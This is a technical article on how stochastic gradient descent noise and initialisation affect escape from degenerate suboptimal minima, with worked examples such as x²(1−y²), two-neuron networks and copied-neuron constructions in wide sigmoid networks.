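# Stochastic gradient descent noise, degenerate suboptimal minima and the role of initialisation

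## Degenerate minima, non-attracting regions and the noise of SGD

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. A loss function measures how badly a network with given parameters fits the training data. SGD starts from random parameters and lowers the loss in many small steps, each computed from a small random sample of the data. The loss of a neural network is not bowl-shaped, so a run can stop at a suboptimal local minimum, a setting of the parameters that no nearby setting improves on, although better ones exist elsewhere. As *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) recounts, researchers have studied this problem since the 1980s, and they noticed early on that such minima did surprisingly little harm.

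Why suboptimal minima do so little harm is still partly an open question. Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, proved that such minima exist even in very wide networks. They also proved that, in a large class of these networks, every suboptimal minimum lies on a connected set from which a path leads to better parameters without the loss ever rising. They claimed that SGD "will eventually be able to escape" from such a set because its noise makes it explore, and that with proper initialisation a run is unlikely to get stuck there.

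Petzka and Sminchisescu prove neither claim. For the escape claim they cite a 2008 paper by Wei and co-authors, who argued that a run in a small network performs a random walk along the flat set until it reaches an exit. Petzka and Sminchisescu add a condition, "with infinite time at hand and sufficient exploration", which others often omit when they repeat the claim. On initialisation, they note that their constructed minima are peculiar. In the simplest ones every hidden neuron has the same incoming weights, which a random start would practically never produce. The final version appeared under the same title in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2021. In its abstract, "escaped" means only that a non-increasing path exists. Whether SGD takes that path depends on the noise and on the starting point.

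### The loss, the update and its noise

Write θ for the full list of parameters, ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on training example i, and L(θ) for the average of ℓᵢ over all the examples. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which L rises fastest, so a small enough step against it lowers L. Computing ∇L exactly takes a pass through the whole data set. SGD instead draws a random batch of β examples and makes the update

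θ ← θ − (η/β) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ), where the sum runs over the batch.

The learning rate is η and the batch size is β. The batch gradient equals ∇L(θ) on average, and its deviation from ∇L(θ) on a particular draw is the minibatch noise, whose variance falls as 1/β. Researchers often measure training time as η times the number of updates. Over a fixed training time, the noise then adds up to a random displacement with variance proportional to η/β, so small batches and large learning rates both make training noisier. As η tends to zero, the noise vanishes and training follows gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), a smooth curve determined entirely by the starting point.

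Classical analyses use the same bound on the noise for all θ. In neural networks, the size and direction of the noise usually depend on the parameters, and the noise can vanish at some of them. *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type* (2021) models one reason for this, which is that the noise intensity depends on the value of the loss. If a network fits every example exactly, then every ∇ℓᵢ is zero under a loss such as squared error, and no batch can move the parameters. This reason does not apply at a suboptimal minimum, where some examples still have a positive loss, but the noise can vanish there for a different reason related to symmetry.

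### Flat minima with and without a way out

A critical point is a parameter setting where ∇L is zero. It is a local minimum if no point in some neighbourhood has lower loss, and a saddle if the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The second derivatives of L give the curvature in each direction. At a degenerate minimum the curvature is zero in at least one direction, often because the loss is exactly constant along it. Neural networks easily produce such directions. For example, a hidden neuron with outgoing weight v can be replaced with two copies that keep its incoming weights and have outgoing weights λv and (1−λ)v. The copies' contributions sum to the original neuron's, so the network computes the same function for every λ, and the loss is constant along the line in parameter space given by varying λ.

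A flat set of local minima may or may not have a way down to lower loss. Li, Ding and Sun (2018), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, draw two functions of one variable, each with a plateau of bad local minima between −3 and −1. Only one of the plateaus has higher ground on both sides. Petzka and Sminchisescu formalise the distinction by adapting a definition from Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers. Let R be a maximal connected set of local minima that all have the same loss c. R is an attracting region if it has a neighbourhood such that every continuous non-increasing path starting there ends in R when followed as far down as it can go. R is a non-attracting region if every neighbourhood of R contains a point from which some continuous non-increasing path reaches a loss below c.

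The definition of "non-attracting" concerns the existence of paths, which gradient descent need not follow. Li and colleagues give the function (1−uv²)², which has a suboptimal local minimum of loss 1 at u = −1, v = 0. If v is moved to 0.01 and held there, increasing u strictly decreases the loss, which reaches zero at u = 1/v² = 10,000. Gradient flow from the same point instead shrinks v back to zero, barely changes u, and ends on the flat line v = 0, almost exactly where it began.

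### Sets that SGD cannot leave

*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin et al., 2023) defines an invariant set of SGD as a set of parameters where any run that starts in the set stays in it with probability one, for any learning rate, batch size and sequence of batches. Invariant sets depend on the loss of each example, whereas non-attracting regions are a feature of the average loss L, so the two need not coincide.

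Symmetry creates invariant sets. Suppose a reflection R leaves each example's loss unchanged, so that ℓᵢ(Rθ) = ℓᵢ(θ). Differentiating both sides at a point on the mirror, where Rθ = θ, gives R∇ℓᵢ(θ) = ∇ℓᵢ(θ). The gradient therefore lies in the mirror, so an SGD step from that point stays in the mirror whatever the batch. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2023) builds a general theory on this observation, and *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (Yang and Ziyin, 2025) extends it to an identity for other discrete symmetries, such as permutations. In Chen and colleagues' version, each example's loss only needs to be nearly symmetric close to the mirror.

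Ordinary networks have many of these mirror symmetries. Swapping two neurons in the same layer doesn't change the network's output, so two neurons with identical incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights receive identical updates and stay identical. The set where they match is therefore invariant. If the activation function passes through the origin, as tanh and ReLU do, the set where all of a neuron's weights and its bias are zero is invariant too. Chen and colleagues count 200 invariant sets of the zero kind and 9,900 of the identical-pair kind in a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

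The noise that would push a run off the mirror is exactly zero on the mirror and, for a smooth loss, small near it. Noise along the mirror can still be as strong as anywhere else.

### One surface, two kinds of noise

Petzka and Sminchisescu use the function f(x,y) = x²(1−y²) only to illustrate a non-attracting region, but it is simple enough that we can also calculate the effects and limits of noise.

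The function f(x, y) = x²(1−y²) is zero on the line x = 0. Where y lies between −1 and 1, the factor 1−y² is positive, so f is zero or more at every nearby point and this segment of the line consists of local minima. They are degenerate because f does not change along y, and suboptimal because f is negative wherever x is not zero and |y| exceeds 1. The loss can fall continuously from a point near the segment to this lower region. If x is fixed at 0.1 and y increases from 0, the loss falls from 0.01 to zero at y = 1 and then becomes negative.

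Without noise, the starting point determines the outcome. Gradient flow obeys dx/dt = −2x(1−y²) and dy/dt = 2x²y, so inside the strip |y| < 1, x shrinks while |y| grows, and the outcome depends on which happens faster. The quantity x² − y² + 2 ln|y| stays constant along each trajectory, so a run from (x₀, y₀) inside the strip ends on the segment whenever x₀² < y₀² − 1 − 2 ln|y₀|. For y₀ = 0.5 this covers every start with |x₀| below about 0.8. The point (0.5, 0.5), for example, flows to roughly (0, 0.6) and stops. This non-attracting region therefore has a basin of attraction of ordinary size, even though almost every point in the basin has a strictly descending path out.

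Suppose the loss of example i is f(x,y) + aᵢx + bᵢy, where the aᵢ and the bᵢ each average to zero. The average loss is still f, but the batch gradient now has noise in both coordinates, with the same strength at every point. Let D be the strength of the noise in y, defined so that noise alone would give y a variance of 2Dt after training time t. If x stayed at zero, y would follow a random walk, and the mean time T(y₀) to reach either end from y₀ would satisfy D·T″(y₀) = −1 with T(±1) = 0. The solution is T(y₀) = (1−y₀²)/(2D).

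In the full motion, noise keeps x away from zero, and the drift 2x²y then pushes y outwards from the centre, which can only shorten the mean exit time. Along this motion, T falls at an expected rate of 1 + 2x²y²/D, which is never less than 1, so the mean exit time from y₀ is at most (1−y₀²)/(2D). The escape claim is therefore true here. If σ² is the variance of the bᵢ, then 2D = ησ²/β, and the bound in updates is (1−y₀²)β/(η²σ²). With η = 0.01, β = 100 and σ = 1, the bound for a run that starts at the centre is a million updates. Cutting the learning rate to 0.001 raises it to 100 million.

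Reaching y = 1 does not by itself lower the loss. Beyond that point f curves downwards in x, so any displacement in x grows and the loss drops. But if x were exactly zero and the noise acted only on y, the run would move along the line past y = 1 and its loss would stay at zero.

In a different data set, the loss of example i is cᵢx²(1−y²), where the cᵢ average to 1, so the average loss is again exactly f. On the line x = 0, every example's gradient is zero, so SGD stays where it is whatever the batch size, and the line is an invariant set. Close to the line, the noise in x is proportional to |x|, and the noise in y shrinks faster. If the noise in x has size s|x|, then x follows geometric Brownian motion, which Chen and colleagues use as their model of SGD near an invariant set, and log|x| drifts at the rate −2(1−y²) − s²/2.

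The first term is the curvature of the loss. The second comes from the noise and pushes x towards zero, because multiplicative noise behaves like a sequence of percentage changes, and a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves 99% of the starting amount. As x shrinks, so does the noise in y, and the run stops moving. Even under generous assumptions, y moves very little. If the noise in y is as large as s|x|, with s = 1, and the run starts at x = 0.01 near the middle of the segment, the expected variance of all the noise that y will ever receive is about s²x₀²/(4−s²), or 0.00003. This gives a typical displacement of 0.006, while the exits are at a distance of 1.

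Ziyin finds that noise makes symmetric solutions more attractive, contrary to the "naive expectation" that a noisier run leaves such a set sooner. In the example with s = 1, the drift stays inward until |y| is about 1.12, beyond the point where the loss starts to decrease as x moves away from the line. A run can therefore stay on the line even where the line is no longer a minimum.

*Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) works out general conditions under which an invariant set traps nearby runs, and these depend heavily on the number of directions leading off the set. If the noise is proportional to the distance from the set and equally strong in all of these directions, noise alone traps a run only when there is a single such direction, as there is here. When there are more, the curvature of the loss or weight decay (a penalty on large weights) has to supply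 the inward drift. Where the trapping condition holds, the paper bounds the probability that a run ever leaves a tube around the set by (Y₀/ε)^α, where Y₀ is the squared starting distance from the set, ε is the squared radius of the tube, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the set attracts. With α = ½, a run that starts at a tenth of the tube's radius escapes with probability at most 10%.

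Noise along the flat direction can also vary in strength from place to place, which is a middle case between constant and vanishing noise. SGD then need not follow a free random walk. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) studies flat directions that arise from continuous symmetries, and proves that SGD tends towards one point along each of them, where the gradient noise from different groups of parameters balances. This drift speeds up escape if the balance point lies near an exit from the set of minima, but if the point lies deep inside the set, escape takes longer than the random-walk estimate predicts.

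### Escape without a climb

Much of the literature on SGD and bad minima concerns a different event, barrier crossing, in which the run is at a minimum with higher loss on every side and noise has to carry it uphill against the gradient. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) show that over the long run SGD visits regions roughly as a physical system in thermal equilibrium does, with the learning rate in the role of temperature. In such systems, the classical estimate of the time to cross a barrier of height ΔL grows like exp(ΔL/D).

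Leaving a non-attracting region requires no climb in loss, so the exit time grows only like 1/D when the noise is constant. Halving the noise doubles this time, but it squares the exponential factor in the time to cross a barrier. For ΔL/D = 10, that factor rises from about 22,000 to about 485 million. Flat exits should therefore be far easier than barrier crossings, provided there is noise to drive them. A pit that does not arise from symmetry will generally have noise, since the gradients of different examples point in different directions, but a flat region produced by symmetry may have none in the directions that lead out. So evidence that SGD jumps out of pits is only weak evidence that it leaves flat regions, and a failure to leave a flat region does not show that SGD cannot cross barriers.

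### Three questions

Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways to prove that training succeeds, by showing either that a run can escape bad regions or that most starting points avoid them. One of Petzka and Sminchisescu's two claims concerns escape and the other avoidance. Sun and colleagues lean towards avoidance as more promising for neural networks. They also conjecture that local minima in wide networks are unstable under noise, but say that a rigorous result needs further study. The example x²(1−y²) suggests what to check in any concrete network before accepting either claim.

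1. **Is there noise along the flat direction and across it?** The average loss cannot answer this, as the two data sets above show. One has to look at the gradients of individual examples on the flat set itself. Noise along the set carries a run to the exit, and noise across it lets the run use the exit.

2. **How long does escape take?** An exit time is useful only next to the length of an actual training run. A million updates is a short wait for some runs and longer than the entire training of others. On a plateau, a long stretch in which the loss hardly falls, a run that will eventually escape can look the same as one that never will.

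3. **What does the starting point decide?** It can settle whether a run enters the basin of the flat set at all, and also where on the set it lands, which changes the exit time through the factor 1−y₀². The chance of starting exactly on the set is usually zero under random initialisation, but that is a weak reassurance, because the basin around the set can have positive volume. A start merely close to an invariant set may be enough to freeze a run.

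## Two overlapping neurons in a small network

The escape claim that Petzka and Sminchisescu repeat comes from the study of a very small network, with two hidden neurons and one output. The network computes

f(x) = v₁φ(w₁·x) + v₂φ(w₂·x),

where x is the input, wᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i, vᵢ is its outgoing weight, and φ is a smooth activation function such as tanh. If the neurons have biases, x contains an extra entry that always equals 1. The network is small enough that one can write down the flat set, the noise on it and the way out.

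### One best fit becomes a line

Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, start from a smaller network with a single hidden neuron. Suppose vφ(w·x) fits the data best when w = w* and v = v*. Duplicating this neuron gives a larger network in which both neurons have incoming weights w*, with outgoing weights v₁ = λv* and v₂ = (1−λ)v*. As with any duplicated neuron, varying λ traces a line of equal loss.

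Every point on this line is also a critical point. Let e = f(x) − y be the error on an example with label y, and let the loss on that example be ½e². At the one-neuron optimum, the averages of eφ(w*·x) and eφ′(w*·x)x over the data are both zero. The gradient of the two-neuron loss with respect to each vᵢ is the first average, and the gradient with respect to each wᵢ is vᵢ times the second, so the whole gradient is zero.

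At the time, researchers disagreed about whether such networks had suboptimal minima. The supposed local minima of a two-neuron network learning the XOR function had turned out to lie at infinite parameter values. Fukumizu and Amari gave the first formal proof that local minima exist at finite parameter values. They showed that part of the line can consist of minima and the rest of saddles.

Fukumizu and Amari checked one case numerically, using a network with one input, two logistic hidden neurons and no biases. The target was 2φ(x) − φ(4x) with slight noise. The best single neuron had an incoming weight of 0.475 and an outgoing weight of 0.984. They split the outgoing weight equally between two copies of that neuron, then computed the loss at a million random points very close to the result and found it was higher at all of them. The network can represent the target almost perfectly, so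 this minimum is suboptimal.

### Which part of the line attracts

Amari, Ozeki and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamics of Learning in MLP*, use coordinates that Wei and co-authors introduced in 2008:

- u = w₂ − w₁, the difference of the incoming weights
- v = v₁ + v₂, the total outgoing weight
- z = (v₂ − v₁)/v, which measures how unequally the two neurons share that total
- w = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂)/v, the average of the incoming weights, weighted by the outgoing ones

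The line is u = 0, and z is the position along it. The two neurons have equal outgoing weights at z = 0. At z = 1 and z = −1, one of these weights is zero, and beyond these points they have opposite signs.

If the two neurons move slightly apart while w and v stay fixed, the first-order changes in the output cancel, because w is the weighted average. What remains is

f(x) ≈ vφ(w·x) + (v/8)(1−z²)φ″(w·x)(u·x)².

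To leading order, the loss changes by the average of the error times this change in the output. With w and v at their best one-neuron values, this gives

L ≈ L* + (1/8)(1−z²) uᵀHu, where H is the average of v*eφ″(w*·x)xxᵀ over the data.

The curvature across the line is therefore a fixed matrix H multiplied by 1−z², which is positive for |z| < 1 and negative for |z| > 1. If H is positive definite (uᵀHu > 0 for every nonzero u), the segment |z| < 1 consists of local minima and the rest of the line consists of saddles. If H is negative definite, the two outer parts are the minima. If H has eigenvalues of both signs, the loss falls in some direction at every point of the line, so the line contains no minima. Fukumizu and Amari proved this result in the variable λ, where 1−z² = 4λ(1−λ).

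With one input and no bias, H is a single number, so part of the line must attract unless H is exactly zero. With more inputs, part of the line attracts only if H has the same sign in every direction. In Fukumizu and Amari's trials with two inputs and three hidden neurons, H often failed this condition, although the condition held for some data sets and starting points.

Amari and colleagues expect H to be positive, the attracting sign, in many cases. The second derivative of the one-neuron loss with respect to w is H plus a positive term, and this sum has to be positive at a minimum, which makes a positive H plausible but does not guarantee it. Tsutsui's *Centre manifold analysis of plateau phenomena in learning of three-layer perceptron* gives an example with tanh neurons, the target 2tanh(x) − tanh(4x) and inputs of variance 4, where H is about 0.050 and the full second derivative is about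 0.7. Nearly all of the second derivative comes from the other term, so H could have been negative and the one-neuron solution would still have been a minimum.

Since H is small, the approach to the line is slow. Under gradient flow, du/dt = −½(1−z²)Hu, so at z = 0 and with a learning rate of 0.05, u takes about 800 updates to shrink by a factor of e. Tsutsui ran 50 simulations with this learning rate and batches of 500 inputs, starting near an end of the segment, where u shrinks even more slowly. Over the first 1,000 updates, w and v settled at their one-neuron values while u and z hardly changed.

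As u shrinks, z drifts outwards, and a run that starts with a large enough u passes z = ±1 before it reaches the line. In Amari and colleagues' approximation, a run with one input that starts at (u₀, z₀) inside the strip |z| < 1 ends on the segment if

u₀² < (4/3)v² ln((z₀²+3)²/(16|z₀|)).

For v = 1 and z₀ = 0.5, this covers every |u₀| below about 0.6, although the approximation becomes rough at that distance. So without noise, the segment has a basin of ordinary size, like the segment in the example x²(1−y²), and a random start can easily land in it.

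### The random walk to the exit

Fukumizu and Amari proposed that when each update uses one example, the parameters leave the segment by fluctuating along the line until they reach the part made of saddles, where they escape. They attributed the length of the resulting plateau to the slowness of these random fluctuations.

Wei and co-authors developed this into the argument that Petzka and Sminchisescu cite. They observed in numerical simulations that, near the line, w and v quickly settle at the one-neuron optimum while u and z change slowly. On the attracting segment, u shrinks to zero and the average force on z vanishes, so z performs a random walk. If the walk goes on long enough, it crosses |z| = 1 with probability one. Beyond that point the curvature across the line changes sign, so u grows and the loss falls.

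Fukumizu and Amari had already measured a plateau near a segment like this one. They trained a network with two inputs and three tanh neurons on 100 examples, starting close to a minimum of this type. The loss stayed almost level for about 50,000 passes through the data (five million single-example updates) and then dropped steeply. The incoming weights of two neurons moved close to their shared value at the minimum, then suddenly moved away from it.

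This run confirms that escape can happen, but it is weak evidence for a random walk. The examples came in the same order on every pass, so their kicks largely cancelled within each pass, unlike when SGD draws its batches at random. Fukumizu and Amari also did not repeat the run from the same start with the exact average gradient, which would have shown whether noise caused the escape.

### One update on the line

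The random-walk argument requires noise along z while the run is near u = 0, and the update rule determines how much there is. For a single training example, SGD changes wᵢ by −ηevᵢφ′(wᵢ·x)x and vᵢ by −ηeφ(wᵢ·x). On the line, the two neurons have the same incoming weights w, so both outgoing weights change by −ηeφ(w·x) and their difference, d = v₂ − v₁, does not change.

The incoming weights separate because the update to each is proportional to vᵢ. With g = eφ′(w·x)x, one step changes their difference u from zero to −ηdg. SGD on the line therefore has noise across the line but none in d. The position z = d/v can vary slightly as v fluctuates, but these variations do not accumulate because the loss keeps pulling v back to v*.

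At z = 0, the SGD noise across the line is also zero because d = 0. The two neurons then have identical weights, so the network lies in the invariant set of identical pairs that Chen and colleagues count. Everywhere else on the segment, gradients from single examples move the weights off the line, even though the average gradient is zero.

Once u is nonzero, d can also move. To leading order, an update changes d by −η(g·u), so the size of the steps along the line depends on u, while the noise that keeps u away from zero depends on d. Amari and colleagues point out that z fluctuates very slowly when u is small. Both kinds of noise also fade as d approaches zero, so a walk slows down near the middle of the segment.

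The noise also pulls d towards zero. Near the line, each step changes u by −ηdg and d by −η(g·u), so d² − |u|² is constant to first order in η, apart from the small effect of H. A single kick to a run on the line leaves d unchanged and makes |u|² equal to η²d²|g|², so d² − |u|² falls by that amount. The average gradient then returns the run to the line while keeping d² − |u|² nearly constant. When u is zero again, |d| has shrunk by a fraction of about η²|g|²/2. A kick in the opposite direction has the same effect, so repeated kicks keep shrinking |d|.

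The curvature H pulls u back to zero without reducing d, but in Tsutsui's example this cancels only about 7% of the contraction. In the same case, numerical integration gives an average |g|² of about 0.007 for updates on single training examples. With a learning rate of 0.1, d then shrinks by a factor of e in roughly 30,000 updates, and random motion displaces it by only about 4% of its value over the same period. A run that reaches the line at z = 0.5 will therefore almost never get to z = 1.

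The calculation assumes a small learning rate and a run that is already close to the line. Under these assumptions, it contradicts the claim that the walk crosses |z| = 1 almost surely. The claim would hold if the walk had no drift and the noise had constant strength, but here the drift leads to the point farthest from both exits, where the noise dies out. A run that joins the line right next to an exit can still leave by chance.

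### Noise that makes the neurons identical

Sato, Tsutsui and Fujiwara (2020), in *Noise-induced degeneration in online learning*, observed this kind of trapping in simulations. They trained two tanh neurons without biases on the target 2tanh(x) − tanh(4x), with single-example updates and a learning rate of 0.1. The inputs came from a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance of either 0.1 or 1. For each variance they trained from 100,000 starting points, with all four weights between −1 and 1, and used the same sequence of inputs for every starting point.

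With variance 1, the two neurons' incoming weights had come together by step 10,000 in many runs. By step 30,000 their outgoing weights had too, so the neurons were almost identical. About 20% of the runs were still in this state after 100,000 steps. With variance 0.1, Sato and colleagues did not find this trapping.

They attribute the alignment of the incoming weights to a local minimum of the average loss, which would attract a run without any noise. The alignment of the outgoing weights is what they call noise-induced degeneration, and their explanation rests on averaging. Let r be half the difference of the incoming weights, w₁ − w₂, and s half the difference of the outgoing weights, v₁ − v₂. Close to the line, one update gives

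s ← (1 − ηC₂)s + ηC₁,

where C₁ is proportional to r, and C₂ = 2r²x²/cosh⁴(px), with p the mean of the two incoming weights.

C₂ is never negative, whereas C₁ changes sign with r and with the error. In noiseless gradient descent, r goes steadily to zero, both terms vanish, and s stops at whatever value it has reached. With noise, r keeps fluctuating around zero. Sato and colleagues argue that the C₁ terms then cancel out while the C₂ terms accumulate, so s contracts towards zero. Their theorem assumes a bounded target, a small learning rate, and a run near the line in which the weights stay bounded and both incoming weights are positive and away from zero.

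The proof has a gap because it treats ηC₁ as approximately zero. When r is small, r² is much smaller than r, so on a single step the dropped term is usually larger than the one the proof keeps. Dropping it is safe only if it averages to zero. It may not, because an example that kicks r also shifts p, so the fluctuations are correlated. In the kick-and-return calculation, this correlation contributes to the contraction. Sato and colleagues' conclusion therefore still holds, but their proof omits part of the reason for it.

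Sato and colleagues offer a further mechanism to explain why the trapped runs stay so long. When the neurons are identical, the network has only two free parameters, w and v. They linearise the update for a single input at such a point and find that one direction always contracts, while the other contracts or expands depending on the input. At w = v = ½, inputs near zero make it expand and sufficiently large inputs make it contract, and inputs of variance 1 are large more often. The linearisation describes only motion among networks with identical neurons. It leaves out the directions that lead off that set, which determine whether the neurons separate again.

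### What the input variance changes

Sato and colleagues also measured the average time runs took to leave a region around the identical-neuron solutions, using 100,000 starting points and 1,000 input sequences for each input variance. The time was shortest at a variance of about 0.07 and longer at both 0.004 and 0.15. They call this an optimal fluctuation size and conclude that the classical picture of a particle shaken out of a potential well is insufficient.

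That reading leaves out the effect of the input variance on the loss surface. The loss is averaged over the inputs, so changing their variance changes the surface as well as the noise. The variance appears in the average-loss formula that Sato and colleagues take from earlier work, though that formula holds for a close relative of tanh.

The target 2tanh(x) − tanh(4x) has slope −2 at zero, so it is negative for small positive x. It changes sign at x ≈ 0.53 and approaches 1 for large x. With an input variance of 0.1, about 91% of the inputs lie between −0.53 and 0.53, where the target has the opposite sign to x, compared with about 40% for a variance of 1.

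A single tanh neuron can only rise or fall, and which fits better depends on where the inputs lie. According to the formula, when the variance is 1, the best outgoing weight has the same sign as the incoming weight, so the best neuron rises. At variance 0.1, the signs are opposite and the best neuron falls. Sato and colleagues looked for trapping where both weights are positive. At variance 0.1, the average loss has no valley there, so the average gradient would drive runs away even without noise.

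The comparison between 0.1 and 1 therefore cannot show that stronger noise causes the trapping, and the shortest escape time at 0.07 may reflect the shape of the loss as much as the size of the noise. A cleaner test would keep the input distribution fixed and vary the batch size, which changes the noise but not the average loss. Even without that test, the 20% of runs at variance 1 that were still trapped after 100,000 steps, with noise at every step, count against the escape claim.

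### Biases, extra outputs and channels beyond the exit

In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained randomly initialised networks on a regression problem, using gradient flow without noise. The networks had two inputs, one to five hidden neurons and one output. In networks without biases, 10% to 30% of runs ended on an attracting segment. The final networks contained neurons with equal incoming weights, and networks of different sizes reached exactly the same loss because they computed the same function.

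When Martinelli and colleagues added biases, almost all the attracting segments disappeared. A bias adds a row and a column to H, which makes it harder for H to have the same sign in every direction. So initialisation gives little protection in the network Sato and colleagues studied, which has no biases, but the danger is much smaller in an ordinary network with biases.

A second output has a similar effect. Fukumizu and Amari left the case of several outputs open. Amari and colleagues argued that the attracting part disappears with several outputs, and Tsutsui states a theorem that every point on the line is a saddle unless a certain matrix of averages is zero. At the one-neuron optimum, only a weighted combination of the outputs' error terms has to be zero. Each term can be nonzero by itself, so the loss can fall if the two neurons specialise in different outputs.

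Amari and colleagues compared the two cases in simulations with 1,000 inputs. With one output, the incoming weights of the two neurons overlapped strongly for about the first 2,000 steps, and the loss showed a plateau. With two outputs, the overlap did not rise this way, but the plateau was only slightly milder. They attributed the remaining plateau to ordinary saddles with very small curvature. They also showed that natural gradient descent, which rescales the gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the output, passes the line without slowing down.

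The set where the two neurons are identical remains invariant with extra outputs, but fewer runs may come near it once the average loss no longer attracts them to the line.

Passing |z| = 1 does not guarantee a good solution either. Martinelli and colleagues placed networks on the line at z = 2, outside the attracting segment, and nudged them off it in opposite directions. In one example, one nudge led to an ordinary minimum and the other led into a channel parallel to the line. In the channel, the loss fell extremely slowly while the two neurons' outgoing weights grew without limit, one positive and the other negative. In Wei and co-authors' coordinates, z goes to infinity in such a channel.

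Martinelli and colleagues found that training from standard random initialisation often enters these channels, including in networks with biases, and does so more often when the target function is rough. The final losses were similar to those at ordinary minima, so ending in a channel is not especially bad. However, a run expelled from the line may enter a channel instead of heading for the global minimum. At finite weights, a run in a channel looks like one that has settled in a flat minimum.

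Recent theory has focused on the set where the two neurons are identical. Ramachandran and Sra's trapping condition requires an inward pull at every nearby point. Without weight decay, this small network violates the condition wherever the incoming weights agree and the outgoing weights differ, because the noise there acts only outwards. The contraction that Sato and colleagues saw becomes visible only over many updates. For two ReLU neurons that are almost identical, *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (2026) uses the chance of drawing an input that distinguishes them to bound the time SGD needs to separate them. Petzka and Sminchisescu extended Fukumizu and Amari's work to networks with many neurons and layers.

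## Constructed minima in wide and deep sigmoid networks

Biases and extra outputs remove most of the attracting segments in a two-neuron network. Researchers long hoped that width would likewise remove suboptimal minima of every kind. A network is very wide if one hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples. In 1991 Poston and co-authors claimed that very wide networks with a single hidden layer have no suboptimal minima, but they used an unusually strict definition of a local minimum. In 2017 Nguyen and Hein extended the result to deep networks with sigmoid-type activations. They proved that every local minimum outside a set of parameters of measure zero is global, and they conjectured that this set contains no suboptimal minima either.

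The last hidden layer is the simplest place to see why width helps. Let A be the matrix of its activations, with one row per neuron and one column per training example, and let e be the vector of output errors. At a critical point the gradient with respect to the output weights is zero, so Ae = 0. If the columns of A are linearly independent, then e = 0 and the loss is zero. A suboptimal minimum therefore requires A to have linearly dependent columns. An easy way to get these in a wide layer is to fill it with copies of the same neuron, which is how Petzka and Sminchisescu refuted the conjecture.

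### Copying a neuron in any layer

The construction applies to fully connected networks with one linear output and a smooth, bounded, increasing activation function φ, such as the sigmoid or tanh. The loss is the squared error summed over a finite data set. The construction starts from a small network at a local minimum.

Suppose a neuron has incoming weights w and outgoing weights v_s, one for each neuron s in the next layer. A second neuron is added to the same layer with the same incoming weights and with outgoing weights λv_s, and the original's outgoing weights become (1−λ)v_s. As in the two-neuron network, λ affects neither the function nor the loss, and the gradient stays zero. Whether the new point is a minimum or a saddle depends on how the loss changes when the incoming weights of the two neurons start to differ.

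For a given example, let a be the vector of activations in the previous layer and h = w·a the input to the copied neuron. Let e_s be the derivative of the loss with respect to the input of neuron s in the next layer, which plays the part that the output error plays in a shallow network. Petzka and Sminchisescu's two conditions use the quantities

B = Σ (Σ_s e_s v_s) φ″(h) aaᵀ and D_s = Σ e_s φ′(h) a,

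where the outer sums run over the training examples. B is the matrix H of the two-neuron network, now defined for any layer. D has one column D_s for each neuron in the next layer.

Suppose the copies' incoming weights move apart by u while their weighted average stays fixed, and one copy hands the other a small amount p_s of its outgoing weight to neuron s. To leading order the loss changes by

½λ(1−λ) uᵀBu + Σ_s p_s (D_s·u).

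If some D_s is not zero, the loss can always fall. With a tiny u that is not perpendicular to D_s and a much larger p_s of the opposite sign, the second term outweighs the first. The copies lower the loss by specialising in different downstream neurons. This works for every λ, so every point on the line is a saddle.

If D is zero, only the first term remains. Petzka and Sminchisescu prove that if the small network's minimum is also isolated and B is positive or negative definite, the line contains a non-attracting region of local minima. As with H, the minima lie between λ = 0 and λ = 1 when B is positive definite, and outside that interval when B is negative definite. Moving λ past 0 or 1 changes the sign of λ(1−λ) and turns the minimum into a saddle with the same loss.

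The gradient with respect to the copied neuron's incoming weights is Σ_s v_s D_s, which is zero at any critical point. If the next layer has a single neuron and the connection to it is nonzero, D must therefore be zero too. This applies to the last hidden layer of any network with one output. With more neurons in the next layer, only the weighted sum has to be zero, and the individual D_s can be nonzero.

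### Many copies

Copying a neuron repeatedly gives m copies that share its outgoing weight in proportions λ₁, …, λ_m, which add up to 1. In the last hidden layer, D is zero. If B is positive definite there and each copy j moves its incoming weights by δ_j while their weighted average stays fixed, the loss changes by ½Σλ_j δ_jᵀBδ_j, which is positive when every λ_j is positive.

If one share is negative, say −μ, then moving that copy by δ and all the others by μδ/(1+μ) keeps the average fixed and lowers the loss by ½(μ/(1+μ))δᵀBδ. The region of minima therefore consists of all the ways of dividing the outgoing weight into positive shares, and a run can leave this region wherever one copy's share reaches zero.

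Extra copies bring the exits closer. With two equal copies, a share has to change by 0.5 to reach an exit, and with 21 by about 0.048. Petzka and Sminchisescu's proof splits the same neuron repeatedly with the same λ, which makes the shares very unequal. With λ = ½ and twenty added neurons, the two smallest shares are about one millionth. The slope beyond the exit is correspondingly small, because the negative curvature there is proportional to μ.

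### The network stuck at 4.817

For an example with a deep network, Petzka and Sminchisescu generated 20 samples from a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of five neurons and one output, written 2-5-5-1, so a network of that size can fit the samples perfectly. They then trained a 2-1-1-1 network on the samples until it converged to a local minimum with a total loss of 4.817.

Next they added twenty neurons to each hidden layer by copying, which gave a 2-21-21-1 network. The order of copying matters for the proof. While the second hidden layer has one neuron, D is zero for the first hidden layer, so the first layer can grow to any width. D is also zero for the second hidden layer because it is the last one. Once the second layer grows, all its neurons are copies of each other, and D for the first layer remains zero.

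B was positive definite in both hidden layers, with eigenvalues of 0.0182 and 0.0004 in the first and a single eigenvalue of 0.0757 in the second. The two eigenvalues in the first layer match the number of inputs. A trainable bias counts as a further input and would add a third eigenvalue, which Petzka and Sminchisescu do not report. This matters because biases remove most such minima in small networks.

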